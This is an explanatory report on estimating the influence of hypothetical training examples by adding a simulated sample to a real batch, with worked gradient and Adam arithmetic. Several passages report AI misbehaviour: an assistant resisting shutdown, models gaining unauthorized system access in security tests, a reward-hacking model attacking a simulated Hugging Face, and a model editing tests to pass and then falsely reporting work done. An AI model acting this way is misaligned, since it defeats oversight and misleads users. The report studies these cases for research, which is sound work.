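# Estimating the Influence of Hypothetical Training Examples by Adding Simulated Samples to a Real Training Batch

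## How training examples change a model, and what data attribution asks

Training data attribution is the study of how a model's training examples affect its behavior. Most of this research deals with examples that were in the training data. A smaller and less settled part deals with hypothetical examples, which were not in the data but whose effect a researcher would like to know. One way to estimate this effect with little compute is to take a saved copy of the model and a batch of its real training data, add an invented example to the batch, and compare the model after the resulting update with the model after an update on the original batch.

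### One update of a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function contains numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which training adjusts.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.20. The loss measures how bad this prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which here is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero. The loss on a longer text is the average of its tokens' losses.

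The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. If the entry for some parameter is 2, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002, and lowering it by 0.001 brings the loss down by about as much. Training therefore moves each parameter against its gradient, and the learning rate sets how far:

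new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.001, this parameter falls by 0.002. All the other parameters change in the same step, and the model might then give "Canberra" a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.20, for a loss of 1.56.

In practice, developers collect examples into a batch, average their gradients and make one update from the average. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the gradient from the sentence about Canberra has a weight of one thousandth in the average, and other examples may push the same parameters in the opposite direction. An example's effect also depends on which model is trained on it and when in training it appears. If the model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, there is little room to raise it, so the gradient from that word is close to zero.

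The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters. The rule above, stochastic gradient descent, is the simplest. Developers mostly train language models with more elaborate optimizers such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to set the direction and size of each parameter's step. These running averages are called the optimizer state. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that, under such an optimizer, an example's exact effect on an update depends partly on earlier batches. To keep the calculation feasible at scale, the study uses the simple rule and takes each example's share of the update to be the negative of the learning rate times its gradient.

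That study also relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training. It treats every example between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on it at the earlier one. More importantly for this report, anyone who has a checkpoint and the optimizer state saved with it can return to that point in training and repeat an update with something changed.

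A model today usually goes through several kinds of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of prompts paired with answers that the developer wants it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt (a rollout), and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model produces its own training examples in reinforcement learning, an example that changes the model can also change the data it later learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) centres its analysis on this effect.

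### Data attribution and leave-out retraining

Every example in every batch moves a model's parameters a little, so the question of which data caused a behavior is too vague to answer on its own. Researchers make it precise by posing it as a counterfactual. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) formulates it as how some metric of interest would have changed if the same model had trained on a different dataset.

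The researcher chooses the metric. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) deliberately leaves the meaning of "behaviour" open in its definition, so that it can be the loss on a test question, the prediction itself or some other quantity computed from the model. The chosen behaviour must be expressed as a number, called the behaviour measure. For a factual question, this could be the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. Choosing a measure for something like honesty is much harder, and a poor choice can spoil an otherwise careful calculation.

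The most direct way to find out what an example did is leave-out retraining: train again without it and compare the two models. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, write this as a difference between two losses. Let F(S) be the loss on some target text after training on the full dataset S, and let A be the examples in question. The effect of A is then

δ(A) = F(S) − F(S without A)

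If the loss on the target is 1.2 with the examples and 1.5 without them, δ is −0.3, so the examples helped. When A contains a single example, researchers call δ that example's leave-one-out effect.

Leave-one-out retraining defines an example's influence well, but it is impractical for large models. The largest dataset that Dagli and colleagues worked with had about 11.4 million training examples, and their pre-training experiments used models of at most 1.38 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example would require training the model about 11.4 million more times. Even if each run took only an hour, doing them in sequence would take some 1,300 years. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on identical data can produce different models when the order of the examples and other random choices differ. These differences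 are often larger than the effect of a single example among millions. Some researchers instead study how a dataset affects the distribution of outcomes over many training runs.

Nearly everyone therefore estimates an example's effect instead of retraining the model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers turn to influence functions because leave-one-out retraining is infeasible. These formulas estimate how a trained model would change if one example's weight in the training loss changed slightly. Such estimates are imperfect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that the examples picked out by three such methods were relevant on average but did not always contain the property the researchers were looking for.

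### Real and hypothetical examples

Researchers have mostly used these tools to explain behaviour that a model already shows. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a conversation in which an AI assistant, told that an experiment was over, refused to consent to being shut down. They looked for the pre-training passages that would most raise the probability of that reply. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one about bishops in the American colonies and another about Israeli coalition politics, which shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal is about to part from its crew, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.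 The larger model seems to have drawn on passages with a similar theme, while the smaller one relied on matching words. Because the search required so much computation, the researchers covered only a fraction of the pre-training text and may have missed more influential passages.

Other studies look for the source of a mistake or of a whole ability. Dagli and colleagues traced a faulty proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, written by the open model OLMo-2-7B, to proofs about the square and cube roots of 3 in its training data. The model had copied their structure and got the algebra wrong. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found single-document scores too noisy to show where an ability comes from, so he sorted the pre-training text of a related model, OLMo3-7B, into 576 combinations of topic and format. He then compared the combinations that support social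 reasoning with those that support scientific reasoning. Making the model forget a high-scoring topic (literature, in the case of social reasoning) hurt performance on the matching test more than making it forget random documents from within the topic, which is at least partial evidence that the scores reflect a causal effect.

A search of the training data can also fail to explain a behavior. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched the training data for the origin of this biased reasoning. It found milder forms in a few per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, but these did not become more common as training went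 on, and it could not identify a single root cause.

In all of these cases, the work is to find or weigh examples that already exist. A hypothetical example isn't in the training data, but the definitions can still apply to it. Grosse and colleagues ask what would happen if a given sequence were added to the training set, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, describes adding a copy of a training example. The added text could also be one that was never in the data. However, the researchers used their method to rank passages from the real corpus, rather than to estimate the influence of text outside it.

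Suppose a company is training a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with rewards based on automated tests. Someone notices that in one task, the model could collect the reward without repairing the program by editing the test file so that every test passes. The model never did this in any rollout during the run, but a developer might want to know whether learning from a rewarded transcript of this behavior would have made the model more deceptive elsewhere, for instance when a user asks whether it has really finished a job.

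The worry has some basis. Such cheating is called reward hacking, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite research suggesting that it could generalize to deception and other dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's assessment of the security incidents describes a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to be more willing to hack its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. But that version had undergone sustained training on cheating, so it would be rash to infer from its behaviour what one transcript would do.

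It is also unsafe to guess the direction of an effect from a text's topic. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* found that training models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, could make the models hack more or less. Better methods than guessing would also have a practical use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) argues that developers need to identify which training pressures make misaligned traits more common in order to address the root cause.

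A developer with enough computing power can answer the question by running the training. Anthropic did something similar for biased reasoning. It resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider set of tasks designed to teach the model appropriate limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This is good evidence about a change to the training mix, but each comparison requires more reinforcement learning, and few developers could run one for every transcript they wonder about.

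Inserting a simulated sample is an alternative that takes little compute. The developer writes the cheating transcript, or has a model generate it, so that there is an actual text whose gradient can be computed. The developer then loads a checkpoint from the run, with its optimizer state, and takes a real batch from that point in training. Updating the checkpoint once on the original batch, and separately on the same batch with the transcript added, produces two very slightly different models. Both models are then scored on the same behaviour measure, perhaps the log-probability of falsely telling a user that the job is done. The insertion estimate is the value with the transcript minus the value without it. If it is positive, the transcript pushed the model towards that particular lie, at that checkpoint and over that one update. Each estimate takes only two updates and two measurements,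 so the developer can repeat the process with other transcripts or at other points in the run.

This procedure has no settled name. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), one of the more closely related papers, also works from checkpoints in reinforcement learning, but it scores the contributions of records that the agent actually collected.

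## Computing the effect of an inserted sample

Computing an insertion estimate for a behaviour measure m takes five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint and its optimizer state.
2. Compute the average gradient of the real batch that came next in training, with the learning rate and random settings that the original run used at that point.
3. Compute the simulated sample's gradient at the same parameters, and average it in with the weight that the training code would have given it.
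4. Update the model twice, starting both times from the loaded checkpoint and optimizer state: once with the original gradient and once with the new one.
5. Measure m on both updated models, and subtract the value without the sample from the value with it.

The researcher measures m after both copies of the model have taken an update. Comparing the second copy with the original checkpoint would be a mistake, because the difference in m would include the effect of the real batch as well as that of the sample.

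The copies must also differ only in the sample. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, met this condition in complete training runs of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They replaced one row of text in a single batch of 256 rows and compared each altered run with an unaltered one. They confirmed that the two runs were identical to the last bit just before the altered batch by comparing hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model's weights. An insertion estimate can be checked just as simply by giving the sample a weight of zero, which should produce a difference of exactly zero.

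Code that looks correct can fail this check because computers round their sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. Speck and Shepard processed their 256 rows eight at a time and added up the gradients from the 32 passes. A 257th row could shift the others into different groups and slightly change the computed gradient of the real examples. It is safer to compute the real batch's gradient once, store it, and add the sample's gradient afterwards.

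### The estimate for plain gradient descent

With plain gradient descent, a short formula gives the approximate answer. Let η be the learning rate, B the number of examples in the real batch, g_B their average gradient and g_z the gradient of the simulated sample. The original update moves the parameters by −η × g_B. With the sample included there are B + 1 examples, and their average gradient is

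(B × g_B + g_z) / (B + 1) = g_B + (g_z − g_B) / (B + 1)

The parameters of the two updated models therefore differ by

−(η / (B + 1)) × (g_z − g_B)

To turn this into a change in m, the researcher needs the gradient of m, written ∇m. Over a short distance, the change in m is close to the dot product of ∇m and the move: multiply each entry of ∇m by the move in the matching parameter, and add up the results. Hence

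insertion estimate ≈ −(η / (B + 1)) × ∇m · (g_z − g_B)

The formula compares the sample with the batch average because adding a sample reduces the weight of the other examples in that average. If the sample's gradient equals the batch average, the estimate is zero, however much the sample would have changed m by itself. Suppose m measures lying and a transcript increases it slightly. If the average example in the batch increases m more, the transcript gets a negative estimate, which doesn't mean that it teaches honesty.

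The g_B term affects the sign and size of every estimate, but it does not affect the ranking of samples that have the same weight and are compared against the same batch, because the term is the same for each sample.

In an example with two parameters, let the learning rate be 0.1 and the batch size 4, with g_B = (0.2, −0.1), g_z = (−1, 1) and ∇m = (0.3, 0.4).

| | Real batch | Real batch plus sample |
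|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.04, 0.12) |
| Move in the parameters | (−0.02, 0.01) | (0.004, −0.012) |
| Approximate change in m | −0.0020 | −0.0036 |

The insertion estimate is −0.0036 − (−0.0020) = −0.0016. The formula gives the same number directly. The difference g_z − g_B is (−1.2, 1.1), its dot product with ∇m is −0.36 + 0.44 = 0.08, and multiplying by −0.1/5 gives −0.0016. If m is the log-probability of a particular lie, inserting the sample makes that lie about 0.16% less likely, relative to its probability after the original update.

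This calculation assumes that m changes linearly with the parameters. Suppose that moving the two parameters by x and y changes m by exactly 0.3x + 0.4y + x² + y². The gradient at the checkpoint is still (0.3, 0.4), so the dot product still gives −0.0016. But the actual change in m is −0.0015 without the sample and −0.00344 with it, a difference of −0.00194, so the approximation is about 18% too small in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error falls to about 2%, because the squared terms shrink faster than the linear ones. In a large batch, most of this error comes from the real batch's step, which is much longer than the shift due to one sample. Computing ∇m after the real update, instead of at the checkpoint, removes that part of the error.

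Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested the approximation on real GPT-2 updates in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. The dot product usually came within 10% of the true change in loss from one update, and adding a term for curvature brought the error below 4%. But an insertion estimate is a small difference between two such changes, so its relative error could be larger.

Taking the actual steps avoids the approximation, but rounding can hide the effect. Many developers train in a 16-bit number format called bf16, in which the possible values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.0016 in a log-probability of −1.6 could vanish. The researcher should therefore apply the updates and measure m in a more precise format. Rounding affects the dot product less, because it computes the small change directly instead of subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

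### TracIn and the hypothetical loss

The use of the dot product of two gradients comes from a method called TracIn. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal influence of a training example on a test example as the total fall in the test loss over all the steps at which the model trained on that example. If each step uses a single example, a researcher can record these changes directly. If a step uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among its examples. The paper therefore uses a first-order approximation of the fall in loss, which is a sum with one term for each example. In a batch of b examples, each example's term is the learning rate divided by b, times the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the test loss.

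The approximation was tested on a network with 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Computing these shares at every step means replaying the whole training run, so Pruthi and colleagues proposed a version that takes less compute by adding up the dot products at a handful of saved checkpoints. They noticed that this sum also approximates the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each of those checkpoints. The example therefore doesn't have to be in the training data, and they called it valid to study an outside point this way, as long as the researcher remembers that the point had no part in producing the checkpoints.

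That condition limits the sum, which treats each appearance of the example as a fresh insertion into the original run. In a run that really included the example, its first appearance would have altered every later checkpoint.

TracIn also differs from an insertion estimate in that it divides up the credit for an update that took place, without recomputing the batch average to find what would have happened without the sample. In the two-parameter example, the sample's TracIn share of the five-example update is −0.1/5 × 0.1, or −0.0020 in terms of m, while the insertion estimate is −0.0016.

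*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about a learned simulator of training runs, but it also interprets the checkpoint version of TracIn more explicitly. It shows that this version replaces the loss observed in training with a "hypothetical loss", which is the loss the model would have had after a gradient step on the chosen example at a given checkpoint, if the loss changed linearly. The paper points out that the real run was probably training on some other example at that moment. The advantage is that anyone with the checkpoints can compute a hypothetical loss at any later time, for any pair of examples.

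Hypothetical losses are convenient, but they give less accurate predictions than observed losses. Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and tried to predict which test examples would end with the highest losses. Predictions from hypothetical losses had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the actual order, against 0.79 for a similar additive model fitted to observed losses. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) They attribute the gap to errors in the hypothetical losses.

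Some of those errors probably came from the optimizer. The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Guu and colleagues say that most fine-tuning of large language models doesn't use it. Their predicted loss curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale, so they multiplied each curve by the factor that fitted best. A single factor cannot correct for an optimizer that scales each parameter's update differently. Taking the step with the real optimizer would remove this source of error.

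In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) actually trained the final checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model for one step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of a target fact rose. They call this test tail-patching. In one experiment, the passages were sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, a separate collection from the web text used in pre-training. Sentences that stated the fact raised its probability by 0.52% on average, while the sentences that their influence method ranked highest raised it by 0.90%.

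Tail-patching is close to inserting a simulated sample, but it doesn't add the sample to a real batch. Pre-training used batches of 1,024 sequences, while here one sentence made up the whole batch. Because no other examples contributed to the update, these figures are weak evidence of the effect the sentence would have had in an ordinary one.

### What the rest of the batch contributes

The sample's weight depends on the real batch and on how the training code averages over the combined batch. If every sequence counts equally, the weight is 1/(B + 1). If every token counts equally, the weight is the sample's share of the tokens, and g_z and g_B become per-token averages. Suppose four real sequences have 500 tokens each and a simulated transcript has 2,000. The transcript's weight is one fifth under the first rule and one half under the second. A researcher who picks the wrong rule may mistake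 the effect of a transcript's length for the effect of its content.

Chang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when searching for influential passages. They summed gradients over all the tokens in each passage, and when they didn't correct for the gradient's overall size, their searches often returned long passages unrelated to the question.

Other training code divides the summed gradient by a fixed number, so adding an example does not change the weight of the others. Wang and colleagues write their equations this way, absorbing the divisor into the learning rate. The estimate then has no g_B term. With the divisor fixed at 4, the sample in the two-parameter example would change m by −0.0025 instead of −0.0016.

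A sample can change the batch gradient by a larger fraction than its share of the tokens. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the replaced row held about 0.39% of the batch's tokens, and the passage they wrote held only 0.074%. Yet the swap changed the batch gradient by about 2.2% of its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The gradients of individual examples point in many directions and largely cancel in the average, so a single row's gradient can be much longer than the batch's, and in these runs it was more than four times as long.

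Most of the change was perpendicular to the batch gradient, and the gradient's length changed by only about 0.1%. Comparing only the lengths, which training software commonly records, would have missed nearly all of the change.

Gradient clipping also affects the estimate. To prevent unstable updates, many developers set a maximum length for the gradient and scale down any that exceeds it. In the two-parameter example, g_B has a length of 0.224 and the gradient with the sample has a length of 0.126. If the limit is 0.2, clipping shrinks the original update by about a tenth and leaves the update with the sample unchanged. This alone changes the insertion estimate to −0.0018. An unusual sample can also push the gradient over the limit, and clipping then reduces the contribution of every real example in the batch. The first-order formula doesn't account for clipping, so the researcher must clip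 both gradients before computing the updates.

### What the optimizer state contributes

For each parameter, let g be the current gradient, r Adam's running mean of past gradients and v its running mean of their squares. At each update,

r = β₁ × (old r) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

The parameter then moves by −η × r / √v. Adam also adds a tiny constant to √v and corrects both averages for starting at zero, a correction that matters mainly early in training. AdamW, a popular variant, also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. This shrinkage is the same for both copies in the first update because they start from the same parameters.

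*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) derives exactly how a change in one batch's gradient enters the optimizer state. The running mean r changes by (1 − β₁) times the change in the gradient. The decay rate β₁ is often 0.9, in which case only a tenth of the sample's effect through the running mean occurs in the current step, 9% in the next, 8.1% in the one after that, and so on. If the learning rate and v stay constant, and the altered parameters do not change later gradients, half of the effect has occurred after seven updates and 90% after 22.

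An insertion estimate made with Adam over one update therefore leaves out most of the sample's effect through r. Under the same assumptions, multiplying by ten gives a rough total. It is more reliable to keep training both copies on the same next few real batches and then measure m again.

The division by √v can change the answer more drastically. Return to the two-parameter example and suppose that √v is 0.1 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. If v stays fixed, the estimate is

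−(η × (1 − β₁) / (B + 1)) × ∇m · ((g_z − g_B) / √v)

The scaled difference is (−12, 1.1), and its dot product with ∇m is −3.16. Multiplying by −0.002 gives +0.0063, so the same sample in the same batch now raises m instead of lowering it. The sample raises m through the first parameter, where Adam takes larger steps because past gradients for that parameter were small. Using the plain formula for a model trained with Adam would have given the wrong sign here.

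In reality v also changes, because the sample's gradient enters the average of squares. For example, if r and the batch gradient are both 0.01 for a single parameter and v is 0.0001, the update moves the parameter by η. An extreme sample that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the batch might raise the batch gradient to 0.11. With β₂ at 0.95, r then doubles to 0.02, but √v rises from 0.01 to about 0.026, so the parameter moves by only 0.76η.

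For this reason, an Adam update cannot be divided exactly into one part per example. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) addresses the same problem, when splitting an update into three components, by using one shared scaling for all of them. Running the optimizer twice avoids having to split the update.

Liu and Li also measured how long the delayed effects take to appear by disturbing the parameters, r, and v one at a time in simulated training problems. The effects on the loss peaked about 6, 16, and 26 updates later, respectively. They then trained two small image-recognition networks and tried to predict which disturbances would have the largest effect at any point in the next 12 updates. The exact effect after one update was a mediocre predictor, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.57. A formula that tracked the optimizer state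 through the later batches reached 0.89 and 0.76.

Some public checkpoints contain only the parameters, without Adam's running averages. Restarting Adam with these averages at zero works poorly, because its correction for the zero start makes the first update almost exactly η in size for every parameter, with the direction set by the gradient's sign. The sample can then affect only parameters whose gradient changes sign. In the two-parameter example, both signs change and the estimate is −0.02, more than twelve times its value under plain gradient descent. When Liu and Li tested Pythia, a family of open language models, they first trained each model for 500 updates to build up the averages. The resulting optimizer state is usable, but it reflects the new training data rather than the original run.

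### Correcting for the optimizer at scale

Running the real optimizer is easy for one sample. For millions of samples, researchers want a formula that accounts for Adam but still takes little compute.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for scoring the examples in each batch as training proceeds. They hold the earlier optimizer state fixed and replace the division by √v with a linear approximation. To test the scores, they took single Adam updates and measured the effects. Within a single run, the Adam-based scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects, compared with 0.84 for scores that assumed plain gradient descent.

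The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure for the plain method, 0.11. But that figure compares scores from two separate runs, one with each optimizer, so it also reflects how far the two models had diverged. The 0.84 figure is more relevant to an estimate made at a single checkpoint. It suggests that the plain formula often ranks samples sensibly but is too unreliable for close comparisons.

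Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, extended the correction to many updates. Earlier formulas treated removing an example as a small shift in the parameters. This works for plain gradient descent, where the update is proportional to the gradient, but it fails for AdamW because v depends on the gradient's square. Deng and colleagues instead changed the gradient and tracked the effect through r, v and the parameters.

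They compared their scores with the results of removing real examples from one update and then training to the end. For GPT-2, the corrected formula's best rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the formula based on plain gradient descent. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the corrected formula's correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 depending on the learning rate, and the plain formula's ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The corrected formula was always better, but its correlation was still fairly weak at higher learning rates.

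Most of the remaining error built up over the later updates. In small image networks, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect when few updates remained, even at high learning rates. This is encouraging for insertion estimates that cover only one or a few steps. Deng and colleagues did not test simulated samples, but their equations would apply to one if the gradient change were set to (g_z − g_B) / (B + 1).

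The largest of these efforts is Chang and colleagues' search method for their 8-billion-parameter model. They divided each example's gradient by √v from Adafactor, an optimizer that resembles Adam but needs less memory. They then compressed each result to 65,536 numbers, which allowed them to search all 365 million passages in the pre-training data. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

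The optimizer correction helped modestly, raising the average gain in probability from 0.65% to 0.71% in the tail-patch test on Wikipedia sentences. The method also rescales every gradient to the same length, which improves the search but discards information about the gradients' size. Its scores can help a researcher decide which samples to test, but they do not predict how much m would change.

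### The cost in forward and backward passes

A forward pass runs a text through the model and computes its loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient of that loss. Guu and colleagues assume that computing a gradient takes about twice as much work as computing a loss.

Suppose the real batch has 1,000 sequences and m is an average over 50 test answers, each of which needs one forward pass. Computing the gradients for this batch and one simulated sample takes 1,001 forward and 1,001 backward passes. Measuring m on the two updated models takes another 100 forward passes. The total is only slightly more computation than an ordinary training step, because both updates use the same gradient for the real batch.

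For comparison, Speck and Shepard tested three passages with eight random seeds, which took 32 training runs of 9,536 steps each, or more than 300,000 steps in total. They studied a harder question, since they followed each passage's effect to the end of training.

With more samples, the cost of measuring m takes over. For 200 samples at the same checkpoint, the totals are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
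|---|---|---|
| Take every update and measure m | 11,250 | 1,200 |
| Use the dot product | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Both methods need gradients for the 1,000 real sequences and the 200 samples. Taking the updates produces 201 models, and scoring each on 50 answers adds 10,050 forward passes. The dot product needs ∇m only once. If a gradient takes as much compute as two forward passes, the dot product method takes about a fifth of the compute. A sensible compromise is to screen all the samples with a dot product that includes Adam's scaling, then take real updates for the few that stand out.

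Scoring every example in a real batch is a further problem because training software normally produces only the batch's average gradient. Wang and colleagues showed how to compute the dot product of each example's gradient with a test example's gradient in a single backward pass, without building each example's gradient separately. Ding and colleagues adapted this to Adam. On GPT-2, their method processed 87.9 sequences per second, compared with 92.4 for ordinary training, and used almost no extra memory. Computing a separate Adam update for each of the 16 examples in a batch processed only 25.6 sequences per second and used two and a half times the memory.

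These counts assume that m is the probability of a fixed answer. If m is instead the rate at which the model lies in answers it generates, each updated model must write many answers, one token at a time. This can easily take more compute than the updates, and m then has no simple gradient to use in the dot product.

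## Adding, replacing, reweighting and removing an example

In the earlier two-parameter example, the effect of one sample on m was −0.0016 when the training code averaged over all five examples and −0.0025 when it kept dividing by four. Both values are correct, but they are the effects of different changes to training. An example's influence therefore has no definite value until the researcher gives a counterfactual specification, an exact statement of what changes in training and what stays fixed.

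### Five changes to one batch

The arithmetic is easier with one number per example, the dot product of its gradient with ∇m. Under plain gradient descent, an example lowers m if its dot product is positive and raises m if it is negative. The simulated sample has a dot product of 0.10. The dot products of the four real examples total 0.08, an average of 0.02. Suppose one of the real examples has the gradient (0.6, 0.2). Its dot product is 0.26, so those of the other three total −0.18.

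An update changes m by −0.1 times the batch's average dot product. For the original batch, the change is −0.0020, and the last column of the table shows the difference from that value.

| Change | Examples in the batch | Weight of each untouched example | Effect on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the sample and rescale | 5 | 1/5 | −0.0016 |
| Add the sample without rescaling | 5 | 1/4 | −0.0025 |
| Replace the real example with the sample | 4 | 1/4 | +0.0040 |
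| Raise the sample's weight from 0 to 0.01 | 4, plus 0.01 of the sample | 1/4.01 | −0.00002 |
| Remove the real example and rescale | 3 | 1/3 | +0.0080 |

In every row, both updates are a single step from the same checkpoint and optimizer state, with the same random settings.

The first two rows differ because only rescaling reduces the weight of the real examples. Adding an example without rescaling also makes the whole update larger, much as a slightly higher learning rate would.

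Replacement keeps the batch size and the other weights fixed, but its effect depends on which example the sample displaces. The sample lowers m more than the average example does (0.10 against 0.02) but less than the example it displaces (0.26), so adding it lowers m, while replacing that example with it raises m. If the displaced example were chosen at random, the expected effect would be −0.0020. A replacement result means little unless the researcher identifies the displaced example or averages over several.

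Removing the real example leaves three that on average raise m. Losing that example's contribution accounts for 0.0065 of the 0.0080 change, and the extra weight on the other three accounts for the rest. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that one replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition. Without rescaling, the effects of the removal and the addition sum to the effect of the replacement: 0.0065 − 0.0025 = 0.0040.

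Reweighting differs from the other changes because its effect is usually given as a rate. Raising the sample's weight by 0.01 changes m by −0.00002, or −0.0020 per unit of weight. Extrapolating this rate to a full example overstates the true change of −0.0016, because added weight also increases the batch's total weight, which reduces the effect of each further increase. In a batch of 1,000, the overstatement would be 0.1%.

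The best choice depends on how the example would have entered training. If a reinforcement-learning run collects a fixed number of rollouts per batch, a cheating rollout would have replaced another rollout, so replacement is the closer match. If a developer is considering an extra document for a fine-tuning set, adding is more natural.

### What a full run has to hold fixed

With more than one update, the researcher must also decide what happens to the rest of the schedule. Training code usually splits a dataset into batches of equal size, so inserting one example near the start shifts every later example by one place and changes all the later batches.

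Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, a paper on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. If the batch size and the number of steps are both fixed, so is the number of examples, and nobody can add or remove one. They therefore replaced the missing example with a blank record whose gradient is zero. With a fixed divisor, replacing a blank with the simulated sample is the same as adding the sample without rescaling. In the worst case, this also changes the summed gradient less than replacing a real example does. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) shows that if clipping limits each gradient to a length of 1, blanking out an example changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing it can change the sum by 2, since the new gradient may point the opposite way.

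*LoRIF* (2026) describes a removal protocol in enough detail to reproduce. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences with 50 random seeds. For each seed, they compared one run on all the data with 50 runs that each left out one sequence. The runs for a given seed shared their initial parameters, data order and batch boundaries, so leaving out a sequence reduced one batch from eight examples to seven and didn't change the other batches. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

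In a larger test, they removed up to a quarter of 232,585 examples and still trained for three passes through the data. The largest removal cut the run from about 87,000 updates to 65,000, so some of the change in the model came from shorter training, as they acknowledge.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a removal that avoids both problems. It takes the example out of a single step, leaves the initial parameters and all later batches unchanged, and sums gradients instead of averaging them. Apart from the sign, this is close to adding an example without rescaling.

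The specification should also include the random seed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores from runs that differed in their initial parameters, data order or batch size, and the average correlations were all below 0.15. A score from one run is therefore a poor guide to the score from another, and a researcher who wants a result that isn't specific to one run must average over seeds. In reinforcement learning, the researcher must also choose whether later rollouts stay as they were or come from the altered model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* gives a case in which these two choices produce effects with opposite signs.

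### How much the specification changes the answer

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) break a specification of influence into three choices: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. An example's influence is the expected difference in the behaviour measure between the new model and the original one. Two methods with different specifications can rank examples differently and both be right, which they call specification mismatch. They use "approximation error" only for the gap between an estimate and the true value under the same specification.

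In this scheme, leave-out retraining and influence functions differ in process as well as intervention, because an influence function re-optimises the model near its current parameters instead of retraining it. A dot product of gradients represents one step on the example alone. The study covers only examples already in the training data, but its definition extends easily to an insertion estimate, where the intervention is adding the sample to a particular batch and the process is one update with the run's own optimizer. The baseline is again the checkpoint after its update on the real batch.

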